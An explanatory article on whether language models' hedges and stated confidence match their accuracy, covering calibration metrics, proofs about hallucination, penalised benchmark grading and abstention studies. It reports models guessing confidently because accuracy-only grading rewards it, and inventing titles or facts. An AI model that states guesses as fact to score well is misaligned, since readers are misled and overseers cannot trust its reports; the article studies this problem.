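# Calibration of Expressed Confidence in Language Model Outputs

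## What it means for a model's wording to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when how confident they sound matches how often they are right. Meteorologists check their calibration by counting whether it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is harder to check in language models because they mostly express doubt in words, with hedges such as "I think", "probably" and "I may be mistaken". A hedge helps readers only if hedged statements are false more often than plain ones, and if readers have some idea how much more often.

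In a constructed example, a user asks a chatbot about Hanne Ortvik, a little-known novelist with one published book. The model describes that book correctly and adds that she "may also have written" a second novel, *The Tidewater Ledger*. No such novel exists, so the title is a fabrication, meaning a specific name, title, event or reference that a model produces and that corresponds to nothing real. A defender of the model could fairly say that "may" commits it to very little. A critic could answer that "may" qualifies only Ortvik's authorship, and that nothing in the sentence casts doubt on the book's existence.

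The model wrote that sentence one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computed a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picked one, usually with some randomness. A base model has learned only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through further learning from human preferences and graded answers. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the main method of this later stage, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. Nothing in this procedure requires a title to come from a record of a real book.

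Expressed confidence, intrinsic confidence, and accuracy are easily confused. Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds, or the number the model attaches to it. Intrinsic confidence is how strongly the model favours an answer internally, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the replies agree. If two out of twenty replies give the title *The Tidewater Ledger*, and the rest give other titles or none, intrinsic confidence in that title is about 10%. Accuracy is how often the model's answers are correct, which neither kind of confidence guarantees.

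Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that the three differed widely in one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 1,500 short factual questions. When they asked the model for the probability that its answer was right, it gave near-certain figures whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement across sixteen samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better. They also warn that agreement is a proxy. Samples differ because the software picks tokens at random, and treating that variation as the model's doubt about the world requires an extra assumption, which they call sampling faithfulness.

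### Scoring ten answers

Suppose the model answers ten questions about obscure writers, five with "almost certainly" and five with "may". For now, assume "almost certainly" means 90% and "may" means 30%. Answer 10 is Ortvik's nonexistent novel. The last column shows the scores for the same ten answers from a model that attaches "60% sure" to every answer.

| Answer | Wording | Confidence | Right? | Squared error | Squared error at a flat 60% |
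|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost certainly | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | almost certainly | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | almost certainly | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 4 | almost certainly | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 5 | almost certainly | 0.9 | no | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 6 | may | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 7 | may | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 8 | may | 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 9 | may | 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0.36 |
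| 10 | may | 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| **Mean** | | **0.6** | **6 of 10** | **0.21** | **0.24** |

Perfect calibration means that, among all answers with confidence *q*, a fraction *q* are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

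$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the "almost certainly" answers are right 80% of the time against a stated 90%, and the "may" answers are right 40% of the time against a stated 30%. Both gaps are 0.1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. Pavlenko and colleagues note that the result depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Two studies with different bins can therefore report different errors for the same answers.

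The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence *q* and outcome *c*, where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the model in the table scores 0.21. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*. The model therefore gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. This property makes the score a proper scoring rule, and it is why the score is popular for training as well as testing. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted this property because he thought other scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to forecast something other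 than what they expected.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 10, then AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

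The flat model is 60% sure of everything and right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero, lower than that of the model that varied its wording. But its confidence is useless for judging any particular answer, because it is the same for the phantom novel as for the four solid facts at the top of the table, and its AUROC is 0.5. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use this 60% case to argue that researchers should put discrimination ahead of calibration when they judge remedies for false statements. The Brier score partly reflects the problem, since the flat model scores 0.24 and the varied one 0.21, and lower is better. Brier also knew about the problem, and in his own sample of ten rain forecasts, the real forecaster scored 0.19, while a constant forecast at the true rate of rain would have scored 0.42 (his version of the score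 runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern range).

Calibration also depends on the set of questions as much as on the model. The flat model is perfectly calibrated over all ten answers, but its confidence is 20 points too low over the first five and 20 points too high over the last five. Matta and colleagues make the general point that good calibration on a benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on any particular topic or level of difficulty within it. For a reader who asks only about obscure novelists, the model's calibration may differ from the benchmark result.

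### Turning a hedge into a number

The calculations above assume that "may" means 30%. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list the common ways to get such a figure: asking people to rate the phrase, fitting a mapping from phrases to scores, or having a second language model judge how sure the sentence sounds. Fitted mappings and judging models are usually based on or checked against human judgments, and people disagree a great deal about how much confidence a phrase expresses.

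In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had 65 to 35 in mind, but the official had read it as far lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had worked on the text, and their figures for the same phrase ranged from 20% to 80%.

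Kent's remedy was a table that tied five expressions to ranges: "almost certain" at 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" at 75%, "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%. He kept "possible" off the scale, reserving it for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the writer could not estimate. He listed "may", "might", "could" and "perhaps" as its synonyms. The sentence about Ortvik's second novel therefore gives no probability under Kent's rule. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents and much disagreement about other expressions.

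Budescu and Wallsten's *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (1995) reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that a probability phrase is vague even to one person. It models the phrase's meaning as a membership function, which gives each probability from 0 to 1 a degree of fit with the phrase. When experimenters asked people for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could cover, the typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". Differences between people are generally larger. In one study, 20 people who chose their own words used 111 distinct phrases for 11 probabilities.

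The probability people attach to a word also depends on context. Weather forecasters, whose profession officially ties "chance" to 30–50% in rain forecasts, read it as 39% when it described an ankle being sprained rather than broken, and as 18% when it described a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot. Budescu and Wallsten took this as strong evidence that nobody can fix the meanings of such words by rule. Readers combine the word with what they already believe about how common the event is, so someone who assumes that most novelists write a second book will probably read "may" as a higher probability than someone who doesn't. In a betting experiment, people who received a phrase also placed it closer to 50% than the person who had chosen it.

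The largest set of human ratings of hedged sentences written by language models comes from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), which collected five ratings for each of 10,000 sentences. The researchers discarded ratings too far from the average for each level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000, and kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its root-mean-square error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 13 or more for GPT-5 as a judge, and it was also cheaper. But the screening had already removed much of the disagreement between raters, some of it due to carelessness and some perhaps to honest differences, so the 7 points understate how far an ordinary reader's rating may be from the predicted value.

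A fitted lexicon can map hedges to confidence levels or confidence levels to hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of 35 expressions to choose a hedge that suits the model's confidence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent each hedge as a Beta distribution over interpretations instead of a single number. Its mean, α/(α+β), is the typical reading, and α+β grows as readers agree. This fits the human evidence much better, although the readers who supply the scores for their lexicon are language models.

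Models are an imperfect substitute for people in interpreting probability words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some words but not others. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 newer models on eleven expressions and found that they ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave somewhat higher estimates for most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which averages about 37% among people and 51% among the models. The human average is itself misleading, because some people read the word as near zero and others as near 50%. Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when they judged the accompanying statement to be true. A judging model with information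 about Ortvik's bibliography may therefore score "may" differently from one without it.

The probability assigned to "may" changes the ECE of the ten answers. At 37%, the human figure for its synonym "possible", the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.065; at the models' 51% it is 0.105. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Across that range the ECE varies from 0.05 to nearly 0.30, even though what the model wrote and how often it was right do not change. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because it depends only on "may" ranking below "almost certainly". Claims about how well hedges separate right answers from wrong ones are therefore more reliable than claims about their calibration.

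### Hedges, percentages and abstention

When a model states "30%", no one has to convert its words into a number before measuring its calibration. Readers also seem to want numbers. In a survey that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 70% of respondents preferred to receive uncertainty as numbers, while 65% preferred to give it in words. But Ulmer and colleagues point out that listeners treat round figures as approximate, that a precise figure from a machine can suggest knowledge the machine lacks, and that people who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread it. Few users ask a chatbot for a percentage anyway.

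People also hedge for reasons unrelated to probability. They write "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" to be polite, hedge more when addressing a superior, and hedge to limit the blame if they prove wrong. A model trained on human text has learned from all of these uses.

If the model had abstained by replying "I don't know", it would not have mentioned *The Tidewater Ledger*. But a model that cannot cleanly separate its right answers from its wrong ones must withhold many right ones too. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They favour hedged answers as a way to avoid this loss. Abstentions also complicate scoring. Tao and colleagues count them as zero confidence when computing AUROC and leave them out of the ECE, so a model can change its measured calibration just by declining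 more often.

### Four views of expressed confidence

One view is that models make both confident and tentative errors because training and tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Yona and colleagues hold that a hedge should reflect the model's own uncertainty, so "may" is honest whenever the model would give conflicting answers if asked the same question repeatedly. A stricter view requires stated confidence to match the chance of being right, whatever goes on inside the model. The most sceptical view is that hedges are a learned style that fits certain kinds of sentence and that they convey no information.

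These views differ on whether models can detect gaps in their knowledge, why they describe invented books and people in tentative wording, and whether their hedging varies with their confidence. They also differ on how readers respond to a hedged error, such as whether someone who reads that Ortvik "may" have written *The Tidewater Ledger* goes looking for the book.

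## The view that models guess because training and tests reward it

On this view, the invented novel in the Ortvik example is a guess, which the model made because its training did not discourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, with or without a hedge. They argue that pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, leads to such falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer.

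"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first uses the example of co-author Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. All three replies sounded like dissertations in his field, but none had the right title or year.

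### How next-token training produces a title

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, and adjusts the model slightly to lower the loss. The loss depends only on what the text contains, so it has no separate term for whether a sentence is true.

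Sentences that list an author's books are common, so the model learns their form well. A title comes after "is also the author of", usually runs to a few capitalised words, often starts with "The" and suits the genre. If the same title follows an author's name in hundreds of documents, the model learns that pairing too. If the title appeared only once or never, the model learns little or nothing about the pairing and has only the general form to work from.

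Suppose the reply about Ortvik has reached "She may also have written". The numbers below are illustrative and treat each word as one token.

| Next step | Probability of this step | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| A title begins | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| "Tidewater" | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| "Ledger" | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The model assigns a 95% probability to some title coming next, but only 10% to this one. Thousands of other titles share the remaining 85 points. Everything else the model could write at that point, including that it knows of no second book, shares the other 5%. Since Ortvik has no second novel, 19 in 20 samples contain a fabrication. Turning off the randomness in sampling would not help. If the words of *The Tidewater Ledger* are the most likely at each step, the model will produce that title every time, with no more evidence for it than before.

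The argument began with Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which first appeared in 2023. Their example is a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. A model could break off and admit that it has no idea, but they point out that it is unlikely to do so if its training text contains no such retractions.

The proof by Kalai and colleagues applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of its training text, whatever its architecture. They reject the explanation that models make false statements because they write one word at a time, which can commit them to a sentence they cannot truthfully finish. People, they note, also produce one word at a time.

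### The Is-It-Valid bound

The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. It divides a set of plausible statements into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. The Is-It-Valid problem is to tell the two apart in a test where half the items come from real text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. Any language model can serve as the classifier. A statement is labelled valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise.

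Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, and err the share of the base model's own output that is false. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first kind is an error above the cut-off. The model produces each of these errors with a probability of at least 1/|*E*|, while each makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so they add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The second kind is a valid statement below the cut-off. These statements make up some share of real text, and a model that fits the text well will place about the same share of its own output below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, because each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be false.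 The term |*V*|/|*E*| allows for the valid part, and δ allows for any mismatch between the two shares.

δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small because it minimises cross-entropy, the average of the loss described above. They multiply the probability of every statement above the cut-off by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* has magnitude δ. If δ were large, this simple rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible model would already have learned it during training.

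A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only the model's probabilities for whole statements at a single cut-off, not how sure the model sounds. As evidence that δ is small for base models, Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

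Birthdays show why the factor of 2 appears. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 80% of birthday questions and knows nothing about the other 20%. When it classifies dates as true or false, it makes no mistakes on the first group and does no better than a coin toss on the second, so it misclassifies 10% of all items. When it has to produce the dates itself, its error rate is about 20%, twice as high, because a blind guess at an unknown birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

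The bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute this mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, since it receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts reliably.

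### Facts that appear only once

Applying the bound requires knowing how much of the subject is missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In general, the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new.

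Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, in the same way. It is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts whose answers are random and independent of one another, so that no pattern helps. With probability of at least 99%, any training method then satisfies

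$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the true answer and "I don't know".

If the singleton rate is 20%, each person has 364 wrong dates and δ is zero, the bound on birthday errors depends on the amount of data as follows.

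| Training examples | Allowance for wrong dates | Allowance for sample size | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 million | 0.5% | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 32.9% | none |

The bound weakens with less training data because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of what is missing, not because the model makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, and otherwise guesses evenly among the dates or abstains as often as the training text does. With 100 million examples, this model errs at most 20.1% of the time. At that scale, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

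The ideal memoriser gets a birthday right even if it appeared only once in the training data. It errs only on birthdays that never appeared, and the ones that appeared once only help to estimate how many of those there are. The theorem therefore doesn't claim that models get facts wrong if they have seen them only once. The proof also relies on the missing birthdays. A model's output cannot depend on an answer that was absent from its training data, so one can treat the true answer as if it were drawn at random after training. Real models have limited capacity and may also get wrong the birthdays that appeared once, which would push the error rate above the bound.

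The theorem applies less well to invented books than to birthdays. Kalai and Vempala note that real publications rarely appear only once, since authors, institutions and indexes all list them. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce invented references, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The question about Ortvik fits the theorem's assumptions even less. Texts seldom list the books an author did not write, so a nonexistent second novel is neither a singleton nor a missing fact with a true answer. Next-token training explains how the title arises, but the theorem gives no rate for such cases.

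### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for calibrated base models. A system that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. By the first bound, such a system must have a large δ, since it does not reproduce the distribution of human text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, because models "can abstain when uncertain".

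Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for every model. One proof lists all possible models and inputs, then defines the correct answer to the first input as something the first model does not say, does the same for the second input and the second model, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs, so a model that answers every such question with yes or no must be wrong infinitely often.

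These proofs concern models that have to answer. The halting proof permits only yes and no as outputs, and the first proof uses a made-up set of correct answers that depends on the models' outputs. Mohsin and colleagues consider refusal but count it as incompleteness. They have good grounds for saying that no model can answer everything correctly, but this does not rule out a model that avoids all false answers by sometimes declining, including on some questions it would have answered correctly.

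### Why guessing survives post-training

If abstaining can prevent these errors, post-training should be able to teach models to do it. It mostly has not, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

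If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly, the one that abstains when it doesn't know will score 60 and say nothing false, while the one that always guesses will score about 64 and make about 36 false statements. A leaderboard that reports accuracy will rank the guessing model higher, and a developer choosing between two versions by accuracy will release the one that guesses. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise also rewards guessing.

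Kalai and colleagues checked how common this grading was in mid-2025 by examining ten benchmarks, drawn from two popular leaderboards and two influential standalone tests. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, so an honest "I don't know" may well score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

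Web search removes some errors by supplying missing facts, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

The evidence for this half of the case is weaker than for the first. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual grading, and they show that this grading is widespread. They do not train one model under two grading schemes and compare the results, so the share of today's errors that grading causes remains unknown. Human raters who prefer confident answers could produce the same behaviour.

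### Stating the penalty

Their remedy is to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

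$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the penalty at four thresholds and the expected score for answering at two levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

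The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

Kalai and colleagues note that some school and university entrance exams already work this way, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. They want the instructions to state the threshold because the best trade-off between answering and abstaining depends on the penalty, and a model that doesn't know the penalty can't adjust to it. They call the ability to adjust behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

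### How current models score when errors cost points

Public tests that penalise errors now exist, and scores on them have risen quickly. The AA-Omniscience benchmark has 6,000 expert-level questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so refusing to answer doesn't change the score. This matches a confidence target of 0.5. When Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Days later, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put Google's new model at 13, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, and reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score. On a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1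 at 43.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct (including partial answers and refusals), is 11%. Readers can use these figures to estimate what share of Carbon's and Fable 5.1's replies were correct, wrong or neither.

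| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

When Fable 5.1 does not give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-ninth of the time for Carbon. Fable would lead by 9 points on an accuracy leaderboard, but Carbon leads by 8 on the net score. With the penalty for a 75% threshold, Carbon's lead would be more than 40 points, though this last column is only indicative because neither model was answering under that penalty. Even so, the results show the pattern Kalai and colleagues predicted, in which the model that guesses more looks better on accuracy, the usual measure.

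A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new one, at 4%. Argon is not among the top three by net score, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

Developers have also started to report errors and abstentions separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and testing report that Anthropic published with the model. It gives the card's key measure of factual accuracy as right answers minus wrong answers. On an internal set of hard questions, Mythos Preview was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The card also covers AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions.

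Some later models have not become more cautious. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 knew more than its competitors in spring 2026 but gave wrong answers more often and admitted ignorance less often.

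The rise in net scores fits the view that incentives matter but does not prove it, because net scores also rise when models know more, and the models changed in many other ways over the same year. Differences between models with similar knowledge are better evidence. They show that a developer can sharply reduce wrong answers even in a model that doesn't know everything, and that some leading models still guess most of the time when they don't know the answer.

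### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The remedy also assumes that a model can apply a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 short factual questions. The prompts used a variant of the rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for abstaining, which keeps the break-even point the same.

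At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than a model that always abstains. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some versions declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which no model with fixed beliefs should do if it is following the rule. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

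A model might fail this test because it cannot tell how likely it is to be right. To rule that out, Moon gave the models a candidate answer, its chance of being correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. Even with this information, the models barely used the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai's group in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four still scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. In another study that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

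Kalai and colleagues could reply that developers trained these models under the old grading, so their account predicts poor compliance. They propose that developers optimise against the new rule, which few have tried. The early attempts are not encouraging. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the open models, on examples with thresholds in the prompt, but the trained model did not follow new thresholds consistently. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. Moon also cites reinforcement learning experiments in which the stated threshold had little effect on decisions, and others in which models each trained for one fixed penalty did well at high penalties. Training against a penalty seems to reduce guessing. But the penalty is stated in the prompt so that one model can adjust to different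 penalties, and it remains doubtful whether a model can do this.

Moon instead applies the threshold outside the model. The software asks the model in a fresh chat whether its answer is correct, converts the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is below the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore cannot increase the number of answers. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5 when the conversion was fitted on questions from the same source as the test questions. It did worse than the instruction at 0.75 when the conversion was fitted on one dataset and applied to another.

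### No credit for a hedge

The proposed scoring classes each answer as right, wrong or "I don't know". "Ortvik wrote *The Tidewater Ledger*" and "Ortvik may have written *The Tidewater Ledger*" are both wrong because the novel doesn't exist, and at a threshold of 0.75 each loses 3 points. If the novel existed, each would gain 1. The hedge doesn't affect the score unless the grader treats it as a refusal, in which case the answer scores 0 even if it is correct. A model trained this way would learn when to answer, but it would not be rewarded for using "may" more often when it is less sure.

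Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defend it as better than the false dichotomy in use now. They also note that their framework counts a long reply as an error if it contains a single falsehood. A reply that described Ortvik's real book and then added the invented one would therefore count wholly as an error.

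Their partial answer is that a model can leave out details it doubts. If it is unsure that a birthday is September 30 but confident of the season, it can say "sometime in autumn." In the Ortvik reply, it could describe only the one book it knows. Under a 75% threshold, naming *The Tidewater Ledger* with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of −2.6, so a model that followed the rule would omit the title.

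Kalai and colleagues are wary of relying on stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and they object that a model could get every answer wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence. They would often rather have models withhold low-confidence answers, particularly from readers who ignore warnings of low confidence. Yona and colleagues, who prefer hedged answers to abstention, would accept more risk that readers ignore the warnings.

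The confidence target and the calibration error also both need an answer key, which much of the work people now give models doesn't have. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", a problem that an answer key could not have measured.

Where an answer key does exist, a test could apply a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, to expressed confidence. The model would then receive a much smaller penalty for the invented title if it said "may" than if it said "almost certainly".

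## The view that a hedge should report the model's own uncertainty

Under the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, "Ortvik may have written *The Tidewater Ledger*" is as wrong as the same sentence without "may". Yona and colleagues think the hedge should count. They use "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning false information that a model gives without suitable qualification. They call false information with a suitable hedge a hypothesis for the reader to consider. A model can then still give answers it is unsure of, some of which are right, without misleading anyone about how sure it is.

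Suppose a model has 60% intrinsic confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If nothing else separates the right answers from the wrong ones, the model can avoid the 40 errors only by withholding all 100. If it states all 100 plainly, it misleads the reader 40 times. Hedging each answer at about 60% keeps the 60 right ones and warns the reader that any of the 100 could be wrong. Yona and colleagues call this outcome reliable utility. They compare it to patients' trust in a doctor, who need not know everything but must distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hunch.

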